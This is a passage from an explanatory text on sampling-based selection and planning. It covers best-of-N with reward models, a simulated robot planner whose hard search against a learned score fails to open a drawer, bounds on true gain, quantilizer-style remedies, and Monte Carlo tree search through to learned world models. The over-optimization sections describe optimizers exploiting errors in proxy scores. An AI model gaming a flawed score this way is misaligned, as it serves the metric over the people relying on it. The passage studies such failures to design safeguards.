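4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the score, and take the candidate with the highest result.

There is no final random draw. The method relies on the reward model being least reliable where answers are least familiar.

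The researchers used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates (N) per question. They trained the small network only on school maths problems, then tested it on school maths, harder maths and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | School maths | Harder maths | Reasoning tasks |
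|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school maths. On the other two sets, the agent did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer, so most of the improvement there came from discarding a bad score.

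In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. The wrong answer had also ignored the required format, which may be why it was unfamiliar. The penalty could also lower the rank of a correct answer that used an unusual method, for the same reason.

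### The planner that left the drawer shut

A planner that searches for the action sequence with the highest score faces the same danger. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured it on simulated robots in *Goodhart in the Planner*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.) Their planner uses path-integral control: it samples many action sequences, simulates each one and acts on a weighted average of them. At every step it sampled 256 sequences, each 20 steps long, by adding noise to the plan of a *cloned policy*, a program that imitates recorded behaviour. The weights came from a softmax over the sequences' scores, with a temperature of 3 for gentle search and 0.01 for hard search. In the main experiments the planner predicted consequences with the true simulator, which ruled out errors from an inaccurate world model.

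The scores came from small networks trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded clips:

- Two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, had 2,000 pairs labelled by crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs.
- A robot arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. A deliberately noisy program labelled up to 2,000 pairs for each task and agreed with the true ranking on 86–88%.
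- Bakshi and Bose also labelled drawer and plate clips themselves, without knowing which was better. On the first 300 drawer pairs, the labels matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time when the person could tell the clips apart.

The table shows the average true return. The calibrated rule in the last row is their remedy, described below.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
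|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned score, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned score, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Perfect score, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Harder search lowered the true return in all five settings. With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. In a recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Hopper is a partial exception, because hard search hurt performance even when the planner used a perfect score. The robot often fell over after the 20 steps covered by the planner.

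The human-trained score ranked 97% of unseen pairs correctly, the best result of any score on the usual check. Its weakness seems to come from 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they left out those 55 and kept the rest in true order. The planner has to choose among 256 similar plans, so it depends on the fine distinctions that the labels lacked.

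In other cases too, a score's accuracy on recorded clips was a poor guide to its accuracy on the planner's own proposals. The drawer score trained on 500 program labels ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly, but its correlation with true return over the proposals was 0.07. The Hopper score's correlation was higher on the proposals (0.66) than on its labelled data (0.08).

More labels helped on the drawer task, where 2,000 labels made hard search safe, but they didn't help on the plate task. On the window task, search helped regardless of the number of labels. A score based on camera images did no better than one based on the robot's exact state. Although the image-based score ranked 87% of unseen drawer pairs correctly, hard search using it opened the drawer in one of ten runs.

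Bakshi and Bose also tried best-of-N without a planner, using noisy copies of the cloned policy's action as candidates. A single noisy action earned 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a score trained on 500 pairs, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates earned only 530 and 375, so picking one at random would have been better. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N they tested.

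### How much gain can a score guarantee?

The remedy rests on a short inequality. Let w be the factor by which a rule makes an option more or less likely, and let the *distance moved*, D, be the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the spread of w across the proposals. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of the score's errors across the same proposals. Then

true gain ≥ scored gain − σ · D.

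The difference between scored gain and true gain is the average, over the proposals, of each option's extra weight (w − 1) times its error's deviation from the mean error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of the error. In the worst case, where each option's deviation is proportional to its extra weight, the difference equals this bound. An error that affects every option equally does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

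Suppose scores are normally distributed and the errors have half the spread of the scores. In units of the scores' standard deviation:

| Rule | Scored gain | Distance moved | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best of a fixed 256 | 2.8 | 16 | −5.2 |
| Random pick from the top quarter | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| Softmax at temperature 1 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Clipped linear weights, bar at 0.24 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 0.53 |

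Clipped linear weights have the best guarantee of any rule. Bakshi and Bose prove that the amount of search is right when λ·D = σ, where λ has the same role as β in InferenceTimePessimism. A planner can check this condition from its own weights. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no rule can guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search.

The designer still has to find out σ. Disagreement among several scores trained on the same labels underestimates it by a factor of up to 2.8, because they share mistakes. The calibrated rule estimates it from fresh comparisons:

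1. Take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and have someone rank each pair.
2. Let f be the share that the score ranks the same way, and estimate the correlation as r = sin(π(f − ½)).
3. If r is zero or less, give every proposal the same weight.
4. Otherwise, at each step, set σ to √(1 − r²) times the spread of the current scores.
5. Adjust λ until λ·D = σ, and act on the weighted average.

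If the score agrees on 70 of the 100 pairs, r is 0.59 and the rule assumes that the errors' spread is 81% of the scores' spread. If it agrees on 90, r is 0.95 and the assumed share is 31%.

With rankings based on true return, this rule completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run. For the human-trained score, it did not search. However, when the person who had labelled the training clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the score and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs, because calibration can't detect a mistake shared by the score and the person ranking the pairs. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded in all ten.

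Labelling clips of the planner's own behaviour helped more than any change to the rule. When half of the 500 drawer labels went to such clips, hard search earned 834 instead of 504. When the planner also subtracted the disagreement among five learned scores, it earned 975, more than the cloned policy. These results come from small networks in simulation, with two human labellers and mostly ten runs per setting, so the exact figures matter less than the repeated gap between accuracy on clips and success in planning.

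### Matching the rule to the errors

The best random rule depends on what the designer knows about the errors.

| Assumption about the errors | What to limit | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| The score never underrates an option, and the average overrating is small | The largest weight | Equal weights for the top fraction q, as in a quantilizer |
| Only the spread of the errors is known | Chi-squared divergence | Clipped linear weights |
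| Large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution | KL divergence | Exponential weights, as in softmax and, approximately, best-of-Poisson |

The choice of limit matters most for rare, badly overrated options. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) works out how likely an option of probability δ can become under a fixed limit. The maximum is proportional to √δ under a limit on chi-squared divergence and to 1/log(1/δ) under a limit on KL divergence, which shrinks far more slowly as δ falls. Suppose an option comes up once in a million proposals, and the designer sets each limit just loose enough to allow a random draw from the top half. A cap on the weights then lets the option's probability rise to two in a million, while the chi-squared limit allows about one in 1,000 and the KL limit about 7%.

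Exponential weights are therefore a poor safeguard if a few options may be greatly overrated. The cap and the chi-squared limit protect against such errors, but that protection is unnecessary if extreme overestimates don't occur.

The right rule also depends on how the designer measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the *win rate*, which is how often the chosen answer beats another answer from the same model. They assume that the score usually identifies the better of two ordinary answers. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then as good as any method, and the chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse. One of their objections to the earlier analysis is that a reward model trained on comparisons has only learned to rank answers, and multiplying all its scores by ten changes their squared error but not the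 ranking.

Best-of-N can still over-optimize by this measure if N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore add a variant that penalizes only the part of an answer's probability above M times its original level, and prove that its performance doesn't decay as N grows. This penalty resembles the quantilizer's cap. In a win rate, however, a disastrous answer counts as one loss, just as a slightly inferior one does, so these results offer little reassurance where one terrible choice matters more than many small improvements.

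### What caution costs when the score is good

If the score has no error, every soft rule does worse than picking the highest-scoring option. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives the same pattern for soft best-of-N, with plain best-of-N better when the score is accurate and an intermediate temperature better when it is not.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues show how much accuracy can fall. They had the language model Mistral 7B answer school maths problems and used four reward models to select among its answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer.

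| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% |
| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% |
| ArmoRM | +53% | +64% |

The cautious rule turned a loss into a small gain with the worst reward model, but reduced the gain by about a sixth with the best one. The setup of the comparison favours this rule, because the researchers report results for the best β in each case but fix N at 8,192, where over-optimization is most likely. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly either beat the cautious rule in these experiments or matched it with fewer samples.

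Drawing the final plan at random can also hurt performance. When Bakshi and Bose had the planner draw one plan at random according to the weights, instead of averaging the plans, it did worse on both the cheetah and drawer tasks. A random draw keeps all the noise in the sampled movements, some of which averaging would cancel. But an agent can average only options that blend sensibly, such as similar arm movements. It can't average two essays, or a plan to pass an obstacle on the left with one to pass it on the right.

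## Monte Carlo planning: tree search and sampled action sequences

An action can usually lead to far too many outcomes for a planner to examine them all. *Monte Carlo* planning simulates a random sample of them instead. The robot planner that left the drawer shut worked this way.

A Monte Carlo planner can use randomness to simulate events, to choose which actions to try in simulation, and to choose the action it finally takes. The methods below differ mainly in the first two uses. Most choose the final action without a random draw, except while the program is still learning.

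### Rollouts

To plan by simulation, an agent needs a simulator, which is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. A simulator is often much easier to write than a full table of probabilities. For example, a card-game program can shuffle and deal without listing every possible hand.

In one rollout, the simplest planner takes an available action in the simulator, continues with random actions until the game ends or a time limit passes, and adds up the rewards. It makes many rollouts for every available action, without ruling any out, and takes the action with the highest average total. Only the simulated events and the later actions are random.

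Averages over a few rollouts are unreliable. If one move wins 55% of the time and another wins 50%, the planner needs about 800 rollouts of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Rollouts also choose later actions at random, and those actions are often bad, a problem that more rollouts don't fix. Suppose move A leads to a position with ten possible follow-ups for the agent, one that always wins and nine that always lose, while move B leads to a coin toss. Rollouts give A an average of 0.1 and B an average of 0.5, so the planner takes B, even though an agent that plays A and then the right follow-up would win every time.

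### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this problem by assuming that the agent will also choose well later on:

1. From the current state, try each of the k possible actions C times in the simulator.
2. Do the same from each of the k·C resulting states, and so on down to a depth of H steps.
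3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back up. An action is worth its reward plus the average value of its C sampled next states, multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. A state is worth as much as its best action.
5. Take the best action at the top.

In the example above, this planner tries all ten follow-ups, finds the winning one and chooses A. It samples events but not actions, because it tries every action at every step. It does not filter the actions, and it again chooses the one with the highest score.

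The planner makes about (kC)^H calls to the simulator regardless of how many states the world has, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Errors also stay bounded as they pass up the tree. If each average is off by at most λ, and the values one level down are off by at most β, then the values at this level are off by at most γ(λ + β). With γ = 0.9, the sampling errors add up to at most 9λ.

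Suppose there are two actions, each of which can lead to any of 1,000 states. A complete tree three steps deep has 2,000³, or 8 billion, branches, while the sparse tree with C = 3 has 6³, or 216. The sparse tree still grows quickly with depth, reaching about 60 million branches at ten steps, and the guarantee requires a far larger C than 3. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 10% of the highest possible total reward, the theorem requires a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, which would take more than 10^800 simulated steps.

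Kearns and colleagues prove that no planner with only a simulator can avoid work that grows exponentially with planning depth. Their proof uses a maze that forks in two at each of H steps, with a reward at only one of its 2^H ends and no clues along the way. Any planner has to try a number of paths proportional to 2^H to find the reward, and 2^H is about a million when H is 20.

To do better, a planner needs some indication of which branches are worth exploring. One proposed improvement is to replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimates of how good each state is, as Simon had suggested for chess.

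### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. If a planner could ignore half of the actions at every step, a search ten steps deep would take about a thousandth of the work. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, use this calculation to motivate UCT, the form of Monte Carlo tree search that they proposed in 2006. UCT builds its tree one simulation at a time:

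1. **Select.** Start at the current state and move down the tree, choosing at each state the action with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. **Expand.** On reaching a state that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. **Evaluate.** Estimate the new state's value with a rollout or an evaluation function.
4. **Update.** Include the result in the average of every action along the path.

When time runs out, the program takes the action with the highest average. The upper confidence bound of action *a* is its average plus the kind of bonus that the UCB agent in Icard and colleagues' study used:

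average(*a*) + √(2 ln n / n_a),

where n is the number of simulations that have passed through the state and n_a is the number that took action *a* there. In a tree, the bonus also needs a constant that suits the range of the rewards, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose a program has run 20 simulations from a state with three moves:

| Move | Simulations | Wins | Average | Bonus | Upper bound |
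|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The next simulation goes to B. A has won more often, but the program has tried B fewer times, so its estimate of B is less certain. If B loses this time, its average falls to 0.43 and its bound to 1.36. A's bound is then 1.48, so the following simulation goes to A. If the program had to stop at this point, it would play A. The program could still try C later, because C's bonus grows slowly while it goes untried.

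The program applies the same rule further down the tree, which corrects the error in plain rollouts. In the position with one winning follow-up and nine losing ones, it chooses the winning one in about 900 of the first 1,000 simulations, so the average for the move leading there is about 0.9 instead of 0.1. In a two-player game, the program reverses the sign of the values on the opponent's turns so that it simulates strong replies.

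Tree search therefore filters actions gradually, giving poor ones a shrinking share of the simulations but never ruling them out. The bound determines which action to simulate next from the results so far, so the randomness comes from the simulated events and the rollouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that the chance of choosing the wrong action at the root of the tree falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

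They also tested UCT on random game trees, in which each move adds or subtracts points and the sign of the total determines the winner. UCT settled on the correct move after about as many simulations as *alpha-beta search*, the standard method in chess programs, which examines every line of play except those that can't affect the result. For both methods, this number grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible games. Plain rollouts kept choosing the wrong move in a significant share of cases.

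The bonus limits the number of bad choices made during the search, which is a weakness in planning because a simulated bad choice wastes only time and what matters is the final choice. Its inventors designed it for a gambler who loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best kind of tree search for an agent deciding what to do in its current state.

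### Where AlphaZero uses chance

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a tree search guided by a neural network. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and estimates the likely result. The estimate replaces the rollout, and the probabilities steer the search. At each position, the program simulates the move with the highest value of

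average(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √n / (1 + n_a),

where P(*a*) is the network's probability and c is a constant.

A move that the network considers very improbable therefore gets almost no simulations. Suppose c is 1, values run from 0 to 1, unvisited moves count as 0, and the best move has a bound of about 0.58. A move with a probability of 0.1% would have a bound of only 0.03 after 800 simulations, so the search would never try it. The planner in the train-yard game overlooked the push for the same reason.

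During training, AlphaZero counters this by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree, with a quarter of the weight on the noise. Each search draws new noise, and most of it falls on a few moves. On an empty Go board, about 20 of the 362 possible moves receive 90% of the noise on average. If a fifth of the noise falls on the neglected move, its probability rises to about 5%, and the search tries it after about 130 simulations. If the move turns out well, the search returns to it, and the network learns to give it a higher probability.

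AlphaZero also chooses its moves at random in training. After 800 simulations, it plays each move a with a probability proportional to n_a, the number of simulations that began with that move. If three moves received 500, 200 and 100 simulations, it plays them 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the time. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero could vary this with a temperature τ, which made the probabilities proportional to n_a^(1/τ). At τ = 0.5, the three moves would have chances of 83%, 13% and 3%. The mailing-list thread *AlphaGo Zero self-play temperature* quotes the program's developers as saying that they set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each game to make the positions more diverse.

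In the matches that tested its strength, AlphaZero always played the move with the most simulations. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, since a move that won its only two simulations has a perfect average but little evidence behind it. The random draw is a way to gather experience while the program is learning, so it is not needed afterwards.

In a 100-game match run by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging the network's evaluations helped, because its errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree, whereas alpha-beta search passes the largest error up to the top. For example, if 100 positions are equally good and the errors in their scores have a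 standard deviation of 1, the average score is typically off by about 0.1 and the highest score by about 2.5. But better evaluations may have mattered more, since classical chess programs later adopted neural networks too, and the best of them kept alpha-beta search.

### Planning over a sample of the actions

AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, which learns its own model of a game instead of relying on the rules, consider every legal action. This is impossible for a robot whose joints can move by any amount. Even with only three settings per control, a body with 56 controls would have about 5 × 10^26 possible actions.

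*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws K actions at each state in the tree and searches only among those. The actions usually come from the program's own policy, the part of the network that gives each action a probability. Sampled MuZero's model gives each action a single outcome, so it samples only actions, whereas sparse sampling tries every action and samples the outcomes.

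The search has to allow for how the actions got there. A likely action has already benefited from its high probability once, by being more likely to enter the sample. If the search then favoured it again for the same reason, it would count the policy's opinion twice. Sampled MuZero therefore weights each sampled action by

(share of the sample) × (probability under the policy) / (probability of being drawn).

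If the proposals come straight from the policy, the last two factors cancel. Twenty different arm movements then get equal weights of 1/20, even if some were more likely than others under the policy. If noise or a higher temperature makes an action twice as likely to be sampled as it is under the policy, the formula halves its weight. As K grows, the result approaches what a search over all actions would give, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

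Hubert and colleagues trained versions for Go with K set to 15, 25, 50 and 100. With 50 of the 362 moves, the program was nearly as strong as one that considered all of them. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few for the program to learn well, but three were nearly enough. On a simulated human body with 56 controls, the program outperformed earlier methods with less than a tenth of their practice. The team trained only one program per setting on Go and the 56-control body, but results on simpler robots were similar across repeated runs.

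The sample can be this small because learning improves the proposals. If the policy gives the best move a probability of 5%, 50 draws miss it 8% of the time. If the policy gives it 0.2%, they miss it 90% of the time, and the program depends on noise and repeated visits to find it. After the search, the program draws its action with probabilities proportional to the simulation counts, as AlphaZero does in training.

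### Sampling without replacement and halving the list

With only a few simulations, tree search can do worse than no search at all. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example with three actions:

| Action | Probability under the policy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 1 |

An agent that acts on the policy alone earns 0.2 on average. If it has time for two simulations and uses them on the two most likely actions, A and B, it always earns nothing. If it instead draws two different actions at random from the policy, C is one of them 49% of the time, so taking the better of the two earns 0.49 on average. Drawing with replacement lowers this to 0.36, because the two draws are sometimes the same.

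Gumbel MuZero draws actions without replacement. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each action's probability and keeps the actions with the highest totals. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. This method gives exactly the same draws as the shortcut in Phillips and colleagues' model of what comes to mind.

The program then simulates the shortlisted actions to find their values and takes the one with the highest

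g(*a*) + log P(*a*) + σ(value of *a*),

where σ is any function that rises with the value. Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.1. The totals without the value term are then −0.49, −1.70 and −0.51, so A and C make the shortlist. If σ adds 1 for a value of 1, C's total rises to 0.49, and the program takes C.

The program reuses the same random numbers at the end because this guarantees that planning never lowers the average value, provided the values are exact. Without the value term, the action with the highest total (A in the example) is an ordinary random draw from the policy. Adding the value term can only replace that action with one that has a larger value term, and so at least as high a value. This is true for every set of random numbers, so it is also true on average.

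Values are seldom exact, so the program has to divide its simulations sensibly among the candidates. It uses a method called *sequential halving*, which splits the simulations into equal rounds and drops the worse half of the actions after each one. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Actions left | Simulations per action, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 |
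| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 |

The last two actions receive about 46 simulations each, compared with 12 or 13 if the program had divided the simulations equally among all the actions. Unlike the UCB bonus, this method is designed for making the final choice. But a good action that does badly in its first three simulations is permanently eliminated.

On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on full-size Go, and a version for chess performed similarly to AlphaZero. The improvement therefore mainly helps programs that can run only a few simulations per move.

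Danihelka and colleagues use randomness at the top of the search tree so that the program tries different actions in different games. Further down, they recommend choosing actions without randomness, because it would only make the value estimates noisier. They turned the Gumbel noise off when testing the finished program's strength at Go, although leaving it on didn't make the program worse.

### Sampling whole plans

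A robot arm needs a smooth series of movements, and searching a tree that branches at every step is an awkward way to find one. Many robot planners instead sample complete sequences of actions and simulate each one. They usually carry out only the first action of the chosen sequence, observe the result and plan again, a practice called *model predictive control*.

*Random shooting* is the simplest version. The planner draws N action sequences at random, scores each one in simulation and follows the best. This is best-of-N with plans as the options, and it has the same limitation. Suppose a random action is good enough half the time, and a plan works only if every action is good enough. A thousand random ten-step plans have a 62% chance of including one that works. If the plan needs 20 steps, the chance is 0.1%.

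The *cross-entropy method* uses its first samples to decide where to look next:

1. Draw a set of plans from a bell curve for each action, with some mean and spread.
2. Score them in simulation and keep the best fraction.
3. Set the mean and spread of each bell curve to those of the plans it kept.
4. Repeat for several rounds, then follow the final mean.

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 3 cm to the right with a single push. The score is minus the distance between the cup's predicted position and the target. The planner starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and draws ten pushes, with negative numbers meaning left:

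−3.1, −2.2, −1.4, −0.6, −0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6, 2.4, 3.3

The three best are 3.3, 2.4 and 1.6, which miss the target by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 cm. Their mean is 2.43 and their standard deviation is 0.69, so the next ten pushes will mostly be between 1 and 4. If the best three of those are 2.7, 2.9 and 3.2, the mean moves to 2.93 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.21. The method needs no formula for the score, but it can narrow its search too early if the first samples miss the best region.

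Like this planner, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 keeps the best 30% of proposals, but it makes no option more than 3.3 times as likely as it was among the proposals. The planner makes a push close to 3 cm about 6 times as likely after one round and 28 times after two, because each new bell curve is narrower than the last. It then follows the mean instead of choosing at random. If the score is wrong, repeated rounds can therefore converge on an error.

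*Model predictive path integral control*, which Bakshi and Bose's planner used, keeps every plan and averages them action by action, with softmax weights based on their scores. With a temperature of 0.5, the push of 3.3 in the example gets 59% of the weight, 2.4 gets 32%, 1.6 gets 6.5%, and the other seven together get the rest. The weighted average is 2.83.

From these ten samples, random shooting would give a push of 3.3 cm, one round of the cross-entropy method 2.43 cm, and path integral control 2.83 cm. The methods' order of accuracy would differ with other samples or temperatures.

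### Two ways around an obstacle

Suppose a wheeled robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and its four best plans pass the obstacle 0.9 m and 1.1 m to the left, and 0.9 m and 1.1 m to the right. The average of these four plans goes straight into the obstacle.

The cross-entropy method and path integral control can both make this mistake. More rounds may eventually fix it for the cross-entropy method, though the planner could run out of time first. A few extra samples on one side pull the mean that way, and later samples are drawn around the new mean.

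Random shooting doesn't have this problem because it follows a single plan. A planner can also keep a separate bell curve for each group of good plans. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) did something similar for single actions. It trained a network to propose actions by raising the probability of those that scored best, much as the cross-entropy method does, and let the network use two bell curves. The network then chose the centre of the curve with more weight as its action. In a simple test problem with two peaks in its values, it reliably learned the best action, while methods that assumed a single peak performed poorly. The trained network also needed less computing than running the cross-entropy method at every step, and did at least as well.

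A random draw would also avoid the collision, since either side will do, but the robot has to stick to the result. If it redrew with equal chances at each of four steps, it would have only a one-in-eight chance of choosing the same side every time. Planners commonly avoid this switching by starting each search from the previous step's plan.

### Planning with learned world models

All these methods need a simulator, and engineers rarely have an accurate one for a kitchen or a workshop. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were combining the same sampling methods with world models that learn from video. The world model predicts the result of an action, and the sampling method uses these predictions to search for the best action.

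V-JEPA 2, a video model with up to a billion parameters, is a prominent example. It predicts a *representation* of a future image, a set of numbers that summarizes the image, instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact texture of a tablecloth. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it learned from over a million hours of internet video. Its developers then froze its parameters and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict how a robot arm's actions would change the representation. The second network learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, with no labels showing what the robot was trying to do or whether it had succeeded.

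In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a person gives the planner a picture of the goal. An action's score is the negative of the distance between the representation the model predicts it will lead to and the representation of the picture. The planner runs the cross-entropy method for ten rounds of 800 samples each, takes the final mean as its action, observes the result and plans again. The researchers limited each action to about 13 cm because the model had seen few larger movements in training.

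They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and was trained on far more robot data. The table shows average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
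| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner was clearly better on most tasks that involved an object. The figures are rough, as the cup results suggest. The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it alone, even though it has to grasp the cup to pick it up.

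The speed of the model also matters. On one graphics card, planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, or about 2 milliseconds per simulated action. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many samples, about 150 times as long per simulated action. At these speeds, a full attempt of 18 actions takes about 5 minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. In the one laboratory where the researchers tested both models, the robot never picked up and placed either object with Cosmos.

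V-JEPA 2 looked only one action ahead in these tests. In pick-and-place tasks, people gave the robot three pictures to work towards in order: the robot holding the object, the object near its destination, and the final goal. The robot spent four steps on the first, ten on the second and four on the third. People therefore did the long-range planning, and the robot sampled and selected single actions that brought it closer to the next picture.

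*V-JEPA 2* gives two reasons why longer plans are difficult. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, as in sparse sampling, and the model's errors accumulate when it predicts from its own predictions. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, which the researchers adjusted by hand until they found one that worked.

Another risk is *collapse*, in which the model gives different images nearly the same representation. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that models of this type are more resistant to collapse than earlier ones but can still suffer from it. A planner using a collapsed model couldn't tell good actions from bad ones, because every action would appear to reach the goal.

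Intermediate goals make long plans much easier to find. In the earlier example, where half of all random actions are good enough, only about one plan in a million works over 20 steps. If the agent has a suitable goal for every five steps, one sequence in 32 works for each stage. *H-JEPA* (2026) addresses how a planner can find those goals itself, using a hierarchy of world models that are trained together to plan from images. In a hierarchy, a higher level can plan in a few large steps and leave the detailed movements to a lower level.

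Tree search has also spread beyond board games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as one of a larger family of planners with learned models. Another, Stochastic MuZero, adds chance events, which the original model left out, so the planner has to sample possible events as well as the agent's possible actions. This makes it better suited to systems such as wireless networks, where users move around and traffic varies unpredictably.

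## Sampling one step against looking ahead

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A pays 5 now. Action B pays nothing now but leads to ten follow-up actions, one of which pays 20 and the others nothing. B's worth depends on how the agent will choose among the follow-ups. If it will pick one at random, B is worth 20/10 = 2. If it will draw five follow-ups independently and take the best, it has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding the one that pays, so B is worth about 8.2. If it will examine all ten and take the best, B is worth 20.

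An agent that picks follow-ups at random should therefore take A. An agent that draws just three and picks the best should take B, since 20 × (1 − 0.9³) is about 5.4. An agent can undervalue B if it bases its estimate on how it chose follow-ups in the past, when it will now choose better ones.

Suppose the agent habitually takes A or B with equal probability, then takes any follow-up at random. The table compares five ways of choosing.

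| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Habit | 3.5 |
| Best of five at each step, scored by what usually follows | 5.1 |
| Best of five at each step, scored by what will follow under this rule | 8.1 |
| Best of five complete runs | 8.3 |
| Search everything | 20 |

In the second row, the agent scores A at 5 and B at 2, so it takes A unless all five draws are B. In the third, it scores B at 8.2 and nearly always takes it. In the fourth, the agent follows its habits through five complete attempts and keeps the best result, so it never has to score B. It can do this only if it can start again each time or simulate the attempts.

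### One step of policy improvement

The second row is an example of *policy improvement*, a standard idea in reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the average total reward from situation s if the agent follows its habits, and let Q(s, a) be the average if it takes action *a* first and follows its habits afterwards. The agent draws K actions from its habits and takes the one with the highest Q. The highest of K numbers is never below their average, so

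E[max Q(s, aᵢ)] ≥ E[Q(s, a)] = V(s).

Choosing this way once and then returning to habit therefore never lowers the average reward. The same is true of every later decision, wherever the earlier ones led, so an agent that selects at every step does at least as well on average as it would by following habit. It does this without working out what its later selections will be.

The guarantee is only relative to the agent's earlier behaviour. A payoff of 5.1 is better than 3.5 but still far below the possible 20. If the agent rescores B after changing its behaviour, it earns 8.1, as shown in the third row. Another round of rescoring changes nothing, because five random draws still include the right follow-up only 41% of the time. To earn more, the agent needs better proposals. If it learns to propose each follow-up as often as it has been selecting it, five draws include the right one 93% of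 the time, and B is worth 18.6.

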